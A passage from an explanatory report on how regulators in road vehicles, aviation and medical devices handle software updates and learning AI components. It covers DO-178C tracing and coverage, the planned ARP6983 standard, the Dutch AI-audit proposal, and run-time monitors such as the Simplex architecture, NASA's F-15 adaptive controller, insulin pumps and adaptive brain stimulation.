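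Monitoring can supply some of the missing measurements. A European Commission presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs separates lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading indicators, such as near misses. Researchers tested two simple leading indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In distinguishing crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead had an AUC of 0.883 and the time left before a collision had an AUC of 0.832. Such indicators could reveal a harmful update before it had injured enough people to show up in crash statistics. But a car would have to record them and pass them on, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* concludes that the rules make reliable data connections critical.

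The June texts leave some questions about AI and updates for a second phase of work. GlobalAutoRegs' list of topics for that phase includes "software parameter adaptation", "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI. The first could cover a car that tunes its own parameters, and the second seems to be about which updates are large enough to need a new assessment. Draft amendments are due by January 2029 and must be performance-based and technology-neutral.

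Japan has asked for particular attention to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task from perception to decision. Such systems may respond more flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. Japan's paper also notes that investigators can see little of how the model reaches a decision, and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. If perception and braking are separate programs, a company that updates one can try to show that the other is unaffected. With a single model, retraining for better pedestrian detection could also change how the car brakes, so the company would have to test the entire driving task again.

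Regulation No. 185 was probably not yet in force at the start of December 2026. New UN Regulations take effect several months after adoption, unless enough countries object. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) shows that Regulations adopted in March 2026 were expected to take effect on 20 October. On a similar timetable, Regulation No. 185 would take effect around the end of January 2027. It will then bind only the countries that apply it. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, and in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) it cautions against seeing them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

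### The Dutch proposal: audit the AI process

On 22 October 2026, the Netherlands proposed extending the audit approach to AI. Under the plan, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes, and monitors the results in operation. The proposal draws on existing industry standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. It is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates.

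Under Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer that retrains its emergency braking model every month has to decide each time whether the new model affects the approval, and it needs the authority's agreement for each one that does. Under the Dutch plan, the authority would audit the manufacturer's methods, and the manufacturer could then release each new model without re-approval.

An authority might learn more from examining how a company tests its models than from testing one of them itself. A day of official braking tests covers a few situations, while a manufacturer can run a new model through many thousands of recorded ones. A standard official test for AI would also become less useful over time if developers kept adjusting their models to pass it.

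But a company can follow its procedure faithfully and still release a bad model. Frequent releases raise the risk of bio-creep and of bad updates passing by chance, and an audit that only confirmed that the company ran its tests would miss both problems. The auditors would also have to examine the tests' error rates, whether the company reuses test data, and which earlier versions it compares each new model with. The FDA's change control plans address some of these points by setting the pass marks for particular changes in advance, while an audit of a company's general methods might not examine any particular pass mark.

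The proposal may also conflict with the 2024 paper, which calls for renewed certification when an AI update significantly modifies a certified function. The two are compatible if the management system covers only smaller updates. If it also covered significant modifications, the manufacturer would in effect be certifying its own changes.

Delegations' positions in the November 2024 debate suggest how they might respond. The Netherlands already described the audits under Regulations Nos. 155 and 156 as useful precedents. OICA did not want a new group to add requirements to existing general AI laws, so it might welcome fewer re-approvals but object to another audited system. The United States considered a full UN framework for AI premature while the technology was still developing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden said in March 2026 that authorities would eventually need clarity on how to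 assess the use of AI. The Dutch plan would give authorities something definite to assess, but auditors would need considerable expertise in machine learning to assess it well.

### The United States: certify first, recall later

Under US federal law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the national safety standards and do not need type approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before sale. They can also send out new software without asking the agency first. If the manufacturer or NHTSA later finds that vehicles breach a standard or have a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners and fix the problem free of charge. This is called a recall even when the repair is a software download.

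In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States under NHTSA recall number 23V-838. The agency was concerned that the controls in Autosteer, a driver assistance feature that keeps the car in its lane, might not do enough to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. Tesla issued an over-the-air update that added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

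The case shows that a manufacturer can change a large fleet quickly, and that the regulator may not evaluate a remedy until it is already on the road. Under the UN rules, an authority would have examined the update before installation if the manufacturer had found that it affected an approval. The American system is more open, since NHTSA publishes recall reports that describe the defect, the vehicles and the remedy, whereas under Regulation No. 156 the manufacturer keeps its update records and makes them available to the authorities.

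The United States took part in drafting the global rules on automated driving and said in January 2026 that it would publish the draft technical regulation for public comment. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. A July 2026 notice, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and improvements after deployment, and is open for comment until July 2027. Manufacturers could therefore end up preparing much the same evidence for the UN and US systems, although in the United States they would not need an authority's approval before selling the car.

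## Software that must trace to written requirements: DO-178C and its planned companion for machine learning

A carmaker with an audited update process may decide that many software changes need no approval. Avionics developers have less freedom, because for most safety-related software they must also show that the code exists to meet a written requirement. That rule comes from DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued with the same text as ED-12C. American and European regulators accept it as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. A developer may propose another way, but must persuade the regulator that it is as good.

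### Software levels

Before anyone writes code, engineers list an aircraft's functions and work out what could happen if each one failed or malfunctioned. The worst outcome sets the software level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Each objective is something specific the developer must show, such as that the tests cover every high-level requirement. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

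| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Level C has only nine fewer objectives than level A, but level D drops another 36, including most of those on detailed design and source code. At level D, testers check the finished program mainly from the outside, against its high-level requirements, which makes it the easiest level for a learned model to meet.

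DO-178C relies on a disciplined process and does not assign software a probability of failure. Regulators want catastrophic failures on airliners to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no test campaign could measure a rate that low for a program.

### Tracing in both directions

Spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after landing to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. In a hypothetical example, the system requirement is that they extend only after touchdown. From this, engineers write a high-level software requirement to extend the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is compressed or the wheels are turning. They then write a low-level requirement that specifies the sensors and thresholds in enough detail for a programmer to write the code.

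The developer must record the links between these layers, and between each requirement and its tests. These links show whether every requirement has code and a test, and whether there is any code that no requirement calls for. The developer must remove code that serves no purpose, but may keep code meant for another version of the aircraft if they show that it cannot run by accident.

Some requirements come from design decisions and don't trace to a higher-level requirement. For instance, engineers might decide to ignore wheel signals shorter than 50 milliseconds. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the developer must send them to the safety engineers, who check that they create no new hazard.

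### Structural coverage

Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Unexercised code may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code is unwanted. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself.

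The spoiler rule has three conditions:

extend = A and (B or C)

A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the gear is compressed, and C that the wheels are turning. Four cases are enough:

| Case | A | B | C | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | extend |
| FTF | false | true | false | stay down |
| TFF | true | false | false | stay down |
| TFT | true | false | true | extend |

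TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the result changes. The result also changes between TTF and TFF, which differ only in B, and between TFF and TFT, which differ only in C. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 cases, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 cases, compared with 1,024.

Suppose the programmer forgot the wheels and wrote "A and B". TTF and FTF would satisfy decision coverage and give the right answers, but TFT would expose the mistake. MC/DC does not catch everything. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both" instead of "B or C", all four cases would still pass, and the program would fail only when all three conditions were true, as in an ordinary landing. A tester working from the requirement would surely try that case. DO-178C therefore uses coverage to check requirements-based tests, not to replace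 them.

### Configuration control and change impact analysis

Under DO-178C, every released program has an identifier, and the developer keeps a record of the source files, tools and test results behind it. The developer must be able to rebuild exactly the same program years later. Nobody may alter a released version without a recorded reason and a review.

When the software must change, the developer carries out a change impact analysis. If an engineer raises the wheel-speed threshold for the spoilers, they follow the trace links to the affected requirements, code and tests, and check timing, memory and the flow of data to other functions. If the anti-skid brakes use the same threshold, they need new tests too. Evidence for unaffected parts, such as the landing lights, remains valid, so a small change requires little extra work.

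### Why a neural network fits badly

A small network for steering an aircraft along a runway illustrates the difficulty. It takes an image of 8 × 16 pixels and passes it through hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to two outputs, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. Counting one weight per connection and one bias per neuron, it has 2,290 learned parameters. If the network uses a common design, each hidden layer computes

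output = max(0, **W** × input + **b**)

where **W** and **b** hold that layer's parameters. The program is a short loop with one decision, whether a neuron's value is above zero. Since a single image normally makes some neurons positive and others negative, it exercises both outcomes. One test can therefore achieve full coverage of nearly all the code, even by the level A measure, and reveal almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway.

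Testers could count patterns of active neurons instead, but 32 hidden neurons have up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) on-off patterns. Many of these may never occur, and there is no requirement for any particular one.

Tracing fails for a related reason. A requirement can specify that the network must compute the angle to the centre line, but an engineer cannot trace a weight of 0.5310 to any requirement. The drafting committee's slides on the planned standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), state that the detailed design produced by the machine does not trace directly to functional needs. An engineer therefore cannot find unwanted behaviour by following links upwards from the parameters. If a hangar appeared in every training image taken left of the centre line, the network might learn to use the hangar as a cue, and tracing would not reveal this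 to a reviewer.

Change impact analysis also loses its value, because retraining may alter all 2,290 parameters and each one can affect both outputs. Everything would therefore need testing again.

Learning in flight would also make the configuration record unreliable. Avionics units commonly store a checksum, like the hash in a carmaker's register, to detect corruption. After the first adjustment, the parameters would no longer match the approved checksum, and a mismatch could result from either learning or corruption. Switching off the check would remove this protection. Two aircraft with the same software part number could also steer differently, as could two cars with the same RXSWIN.

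### Changes that DO-178C allows in service

DO-178C provides for software that changes after delivery. A technician can install field-loadable software without removing the equipment from the aircraft. The system must detect a corrupted or incomplete load, and the developer must consider what would happen if someone installed the wrong version. Other safeguards prevent loading from starting by accident, such as in flight, and ensure that the displayed part number is correct. The developer has verified the new version before it is loaded, so field loading changes only how the software is delivered.

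Parameter data files hold values that a program reads, such as the size of a fuel tank. If the developer has verified the program for every permitted value, only the new file has to be checked when a value changes. Suppose a file can set the maximum flap speed anywhere from 150 to 200 knots. Engineers can test the program across that range once and later change the value from 170 to 180 knots without verifying the program again.

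Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this option for a network's weights because trying just two values for each of the runway network's 2,290 parameters would produce about 10⁶⁸⁹ combinations.

An airline may change user-modifiable software without a review by the regulator or the original developer, as long as the changes stay within limits set at certification. For example, the airline might choose which engine readings go into a maintenance report. The developer must show that nothing the airline puts in the modifiable part can harm the protected software or reduce safety. If software keeps the two parts separate, it needs the same assurance level as the functions it protects.

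A learning model could run under the same conditions if none of its outputs could affect safety. It could not control steering or braking unless something else, such as a run-time monitor, kept its outputs within safe limits.

### The planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324

In 2019, the engineering standards body SAE International formed a joint committee with EUROCAE to write guidance for learned software. The document will have two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. DO-178C will continue to apply to conventional software, while the new standard will cover the machine learning constituent, which the committee defines as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run.

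The first issue will cover only non-adaptive models that developers train offline by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. It will also stop at level C, so a developer whose safety assessment requires level A or B will not be able to use it. The committee describes the ban on online learning as a way to limit risk. In its slides, the committee treats a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and has no category for a model that is still improving.

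The committee missed its publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. That date looks tight because the committee has a meeting scheduled for 7 December.

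A second edition is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The committee expects its study of what that would require to finish in June 2027. The Air Current points out that even a published standard becomes a means of compliance only if regulators accept it.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The draft builds on learning assurance, an idea from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Learning assurance activities are meant to provide confidence that the training data are correct and complete, and that the model will perform well on new data. In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean arranged these activities in a W-shaped process.

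Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W joins two of these, one for training the model and one for putting it into the aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

1. Engineers assign requirements to the learned component.
2. They collect, label and process data to match those requirements, and divide the data into training, validation and test sets.
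3. They choose the measures of success, the candidate designs and the training environment.
4. They train models and use the validation set to select the best.
5. They evaluate the chosen model on the test set, and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use.
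8. An independent check confirms that the data met the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.
9. Finally, engineers verify the requirements for the whole system.

The sixth step can introduce errors even if training went well. For example, rounding the parameters to fit a smaller processor can change some outputs. Cima and colleagues also warn that testing several models on the test set can invalidate the evidence about performance on new data, so it needs careful control. Sunaryono measured a similar problem in updates that developers had selected by validation score.

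The W-shaped process moves much of the tracing from code to data. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, gives the example of a hypothetical level D system for aerial refuelling. A network has to find F-15 and F-16 fighters in images from a tanker aircraft's cameras. One requirement is that the system work under clear and cloudy skies. The engineers refine this into four lighting conditions, sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons, and require each to make up 25% of the images in the main datasets. A reviewer can trace the weather requirement to the image files, but not to individual weights.

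These links can be complete and still misleading. The example sorts images into lighting conditions by average brightness, but the tanker flies over both sea and desert, and pale sand under cloud could be as bright as dark water in sunshine. Brightness also seems unlikely to separate morning from afternoon. A dataset could therefore appear to meet the 25% rule but contain too few cloudy images.

No standard test can establish whether a dataset is complete. *MLEAP*, an EASA research project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. It tested a range of methods on tables and images, and none could isolate even some of those factors. The methods were useful, but experts had to interpret the results. An auditor who confirms that a developer followed the W-shaped process may therefore still have to rely on judgement about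 the data.

If the developer retrains the model, the data and learning checks must also cover the new version. The W-shaped process allows such an update, but the update takes more work than changing one threshold in conventional code.

### EASA's rules and the FAA's distinction

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. EASA says they are meant to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

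Comments on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The planned rules are detailed specifications, which de Cacqueray and colleagues describe as soft law.

EASA's technical guidance is further ahead. Its concept papers on human assistance and human-AI teaming cover models that developers freeze before approval. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. A developer can train a reinforcement learning system in a simulator and then lock it, so this addition does not in itself allow learning in flight.

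In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguishes learned systems, which correspond to locked models, from learning systems, which correspond to adaptive ones. The FAA can assess a learned system as a fixed design and a retrained version as a new design. Somebody would have to keep checking a learning system in use, because evidence gathered before service would not be enough. The roadmap sets no requirements for either kind, and the first issue of ARP6983 will offer no method for learning systems.

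### A runway alignment system at level A

The limit at level C leaves open how anyone could approve a learned model for a more critical function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explores one approach. GE researchers did the study for the FAA, which published it in July 2026 but does not treat it as policy.

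Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit. An input filter in each unit blocks images unlike the training data, and a trained network computes the aircraft's position and angle. The flight management system compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Lost or incorrect steering could be catastrophic, so the researchers assumed level A.

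They did not argue from DO-178C's objectives for the networks. They used the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. A product is acceptable if it has three properties:

- **Intent.** The written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people want it to do.
- **Correctness.** The product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
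- **Innocuity.** Any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Each property needs its own argument, and the developer must support that argument's premises with evidence. The cameras, autopilot and other conventional parts can still follow existing standards such as DO-178C.

Innocuity was the hardest to argue. In ordinary code, a developer can find and remove a part that no requirement calls for, but a network has no such identifiable parts. Paul and colleagues instead try to list every way the network could contribute to an accident. They count a wrong answer to a normal image as a failure condition, even though occasional mistakes are expected. A requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output must then address each failure condition.

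One such requirement is that the training data must include all known natural variations that could affect the output. It is a derived requirement because it does not trace to a higher one. Another is that the flight management system must announce a failure if all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

The second requirement is easy to program and test, but it misses some errors. If two units make the same mistake and the third is right, they do not all disagree, so the rule triggers no warning. Networks with similar training could easily fail together, for example in darkness. During the delay before the announcement, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 30 metres at ten cycles a second, or 300 metres at one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were recorded. Paul and colleagues present the three-camera arrangement only as a simple illustration,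 and a real design would need more.

The researchers used an existing neural network with the 8 × 16-pixel input described above. Its developers had trained it on 179,327 flight-simulator images of one runway, seen from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna. Versions trained in one kind of light could fail badly in another. The one trained only on morning images had an average squared error of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 15.7, still four to six times the error by day or under cloud. These figures combine errors in position and angle, so they do not show how far an aircraft would stray from the centre line.

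The test set contained 26,396 images. Even if the network had made no dangerous errors and every image counted as an independent trial, the test would show with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 8,800 images. Successive images from one simulated runway are far from independent, so the assurance would be weaker than that. Developers of conventional software avoid this calculation because they do not expect correct code to fail at random. A neural network is expected to make some errors, so its error rate becomes part of the safety case.

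Paul and colleagues list that rate among their open questions. They also do not know how best to define an abnormal image for the input filter, test whether a complex dataset is representative, or detect a network's failures during operation. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list of failure conditions complete, although the innocuity argument depends on it. The study therefore gives a structure for a level A argument but not the evidence to support its premises. It also covers only networks trained before deployment, not systems that learn in flight.

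### Is requirement tracing too strict?

Some people in the field think full tracing is the wrong test for learned software. Developers use machine learning for tasks such as finding a runway in fog because nobody can write a rule that says which pixels make up the runway. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. In a paper published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, EASA accepts that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. Insisting on full tracing could therefore keep out equipment that would prevent accidents.

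Tracing also does not show whether the requirements were right. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the flight control software pushed the nose down as its designers had specified, but it was responding to a single faulty sensor.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, takes the opposite view. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the ECA argues that calling a system "AI" does not justify controlling or understanding it less. It wants people to be able to examine after a failure how a system reached its output, so it considers black-box systems unsuitable.

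The critics are right about the downward links, because a developer can show that a network meets a requirement by testing it on independent data, without explaining each weight, if the data represent real operations. The upward links are harder to give up. They help reviewers find behaviour that nobody requested, which no test on a finite set of images can rule out. At level D, DO-178C already accepts software without most of this detailed evidence, and the planned standard would accept a different kind of evidence up to level C. At levels A and B, the developer would need some other protection against unwanted behaviour. In the runway study, much of that protection comes from the flight management system, which compares three numbers using a rule that an engineer can trace, code and test under DO-178C.

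## Adaptation inside fixed limits

An alternative to approving each change is to let a complex component change and focus engineering effort on a run-time monitor, a simpler component that checks the complex one during operation and can override it. The regulator then needs evidence that the monitor and its fallback keep the product safe whatever the complex component does. The comparison rule in the runway study, which is outside the neural networks, is a simple example. The "guardrails" that the FDA suggests for automatic changes are limits of this general kind.

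### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and may contain a neural network or other components that are hard to verify. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches between the two. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a sophisticated flight controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the term "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper on control systems, and credit Lui Sha with applying the design to aircraft in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

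The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A car travelling at motorway speed 10 metres from a wall has not yet hit anything, but no backup controller can prevent a crash. Engineers therefore work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the safety controller can always keep the system safe, and the switch must happen before the system leaves it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test that the decision module can run at every control interval. The test assumes that the complex controller stays in charge for one more interval and the safety controller then takes over permanently. If this could lead to an unsafe state, before or after the switch, the module must switch immediately.

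A system that starts in the recovery region and passes this test at every step never leaves the region, provided the safety controller and the decision module both work correctly. This holds for any complex controller, including one that has just changed its own parameters.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) makes this design an industry standard, mainly for unmanned aircraft. In the standard, a "complex function" is any component that has not gone through accepted assurance such as DO-178C. The developer surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks data before the monitor uses them.

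The standard distinguishes two limits. The predefined bounds are the limits of safe behaviour, and if the aircraft crosses them, the arrangement has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds and is the point at which the monitor switches to the recovery function. The gap between the two has to be large enough for the monitor to detect the problem and start the recovery function, and for that function to take effect.

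A developer must also work out where the protection applies:

covered conditions = (conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour) ∩ (conditions where a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe)

The symbol ∩ means that a condition is covered only if a monitor would detect a problem and trigger a recovery function that can correct it. ASTM does not allow the aircraft to use the system outside the covered conditions.

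According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a group that includes FAA and Boeing staff, the protective components need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, that is level A, which a short conventional program can meet far more easily than a neural network can. ASTM also intends to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the certification. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a monitor to restrain it and a pilot as the second backup. In another, the pilot is the unassured component. Some F-16s carry a system that leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then pulls up and hands control back.

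### Stopping in time

A car with a learned planner shows how the switching rule works in numbers. It is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and they then slow it by 5 m/s². It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop. If the monitor measures the clear gap ahead ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks, so the planner may choose freely as long as the gap exceeds 52 metres. If the planner could also accelerate by 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the car would need slightly longer to stop, and the minimum gap would be about 53.4 metres. At or below the minimum, the monitor applies the brakes.

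Retraining the planner does not change these figures, so the evidence for the monitor remains valid after an update. The same is true if the planner changes its own parameters overnight, as long as it cannot alter the monitor or exceed the assumed acceleration.

The figures depend on the road surface. If rain halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop. With a monitor still set for a dry road, braking would start at 50 metres and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle, and if it relies on the same camera network as the planner, both may miss the same pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicated computers remain vulnerable to shared faults of this kind, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors.

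### Learning in flight on NASA's F-15

NASA tested a learning flight controller on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. In 2006, as Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe, the team let neural networks learn in flight while the flight computers simulated damage. A fixed controller turned the pilot's stick movements into commands, and the networks added corrections when the aircraft did not respond as intended. Their weights changed by a rule of this form:

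change in weight = −G × (error × input + L × |error| × weight)

G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights towards zero so that they do not grow too large. Nobody reviewed the individual changes, so these networks were fully adaptive.

The networks ran on a single computer with no duplicate, and the team worried most that a fault would suddenly command a control surface to move as far as it could. The engineers capped the networks' weights and set fixed limits on the aircraft's speed, altitude, angles and acceleration. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, it returned to conventional control.

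*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) reports a simulated fault in which the acceleration limit acted too late. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, six times normal gravity, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The monitor had measured the right quantity and switched at the set limit, but that limit left no room to recover.

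The engineers then added a "floating limiter", a moving window around each network command. Inside the window, commands could change as fast as the control surfaces allowed. The window followed them slowly, so a command that kept moving in one direction soon reached the window's edge. The limiter then restricted the command and signalled the network to stop learning. If the command kept pressing against the edge for another 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the limiter disengaged the network. In the same simulated fault, acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g.

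Learning helped with one kind of simulated damage. The team made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In the most severe case flown with learning, the margin was 46 degrees with learning and 17 without. However, the weights never clearly settled. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, they kept changing and one reached its cap, so measurements from the first manoeuvre no longer described the aircraft after the second.

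The results were worse when the computers froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control pitch and much of the roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that learning generally improved the pitch response but could introduce a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections make the rocking worse. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 worst, one pilot rated precise sideways control at 7 in two of the three stabilator tests with learning on. Without learning, the same pilot had given those two tests overall ratings of 4 and 3 for precise flying.

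Changing a network weight could have corrected the rolling, but a safeguard prevented the change. The engineers had programmed the networks to ignore small errors so that they would not adapt constantly, and the roll errors were small enough to be ignored. An aircraft can oscillate like this without exceeding any acceleration limit. The limits protected the aircraft's structure and pilot from violent commands but did not ensure that it flew well.

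NASA flew the aircraft for research, so the tests do not show what a civil regulator would accept. The team's own rule was to avoid any flight condition in which a simulated fault pushed the predicted structural load above 80% of the design limit, unless further analysis cleared it. Learning and the floating limiter worked on board without a data link. But the model that calculated structural loads was too big for the flight computer, and Bomben and colleagues concluded it would not have been accurate enough for an onboard monitor anyway. Engineers on the ground used it to watch the loads during the flight, which they could not have done without radio contact.

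### Insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies do not make. Too little leaves blood glucose high, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death. Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, combines a glucose sensor with a small pump, called a Pod, worn on the skin. Its software recalculates insulin delivery every five minutes from current and predicted glucose, according to the manufacturer's summary for the FDA, republished by the consultancy Innolitics.

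The system adapts its estimate of how much insulin the person needs in a day. It updates this estimate from recent use at each change of Pod, about every three days, without a doctor's approval. A new dose after a new reading is not adaptation, because a fixed formula can produce it.

Some limits stay fixed. The user can choose a glucose target only between 110 and 150 mg/dL. If the pump receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed background rate, and it returns to automatic dosing when readings resume. The user can also turn the automation off.

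The FDA created a category for such controllers in 2019, when it authorised a similar product from Tandem Diabetes Care. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to provide clinical data from the kind of people who will use the device, and to show that treatment stays safe when the link to the sensor or pump fails. The controller must handle data outside the specified range and record commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Manufacturers must also show that they have a tested control for every hazard, but the FDA does not require them to calculate a Simplex-style recovery region.

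Omnipod 5 met these conditions in January 2022 through the 510(k) route, with Tandem's product as its predicate. In a trial of 240 people, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose by 15.6 percentage points in children and 9.3 points in adolescents and adults, compared with a period on their usual treatment. There were three cases of severe low blood glucose and one of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The reported rates imply about three months of use per person, enough for some thirty updates of the insulin estimate, so the trial tested the system while it was adapting. The trial had no separate control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra attention that trial participants receive.

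The system does not need the internet to calculate doses. The algorithm is on the Pod, according to a later FDA clearance record (2025), and the sensor sends its readings over a short-range Bluetooth link.

### Brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from an implanted device. According to the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, the standard treatment delivers these pulses at a constant level. In February 2025, Medtronic (2025) announced FDA approval of a system that adjusts stimulation to the patient's brain activity in real time.

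The implant works offline. It measures beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen as movement symptoms get worse. In one mode, it increases stimulation when the signal rises above an upper threshold, decreases it when the signal falls below a lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A clinician sets both thresholds and the weakest and strongest stimulation allowed, and these settings stay fixed until the next programming session. Despite its name, adaptive stimulation is therefore closer to a locked model, because the signal changes its output but not its parameters. The stimulation limits are easy to justify because the clinician can test both on the patient before the device starts adjusting stimulation between them.

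The approval relied on the ADAPT-PD trial. According to *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review of the field, the researchers excluded about a third of the 68 participants from the analysis because they could not tolerate the adaptive treatment or their brain signal was too poor. Only 30 tolerated both modes tested, though 43 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for longer follow-up. Adaptive stimulation did better than constant stimulation in roughly 45% to 65% of patients, depending on the mode.

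*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients on the commercial system, six of whom chose to keep it. The researchers also had to deal with artifacts, electrical disturbances in the recording that made the device adjust stimulation wrongly. When this happens, stimulation can stay within its limits and still be too weak or too strong for the patient's symptoms at that moment.

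### Monitors that trip too often

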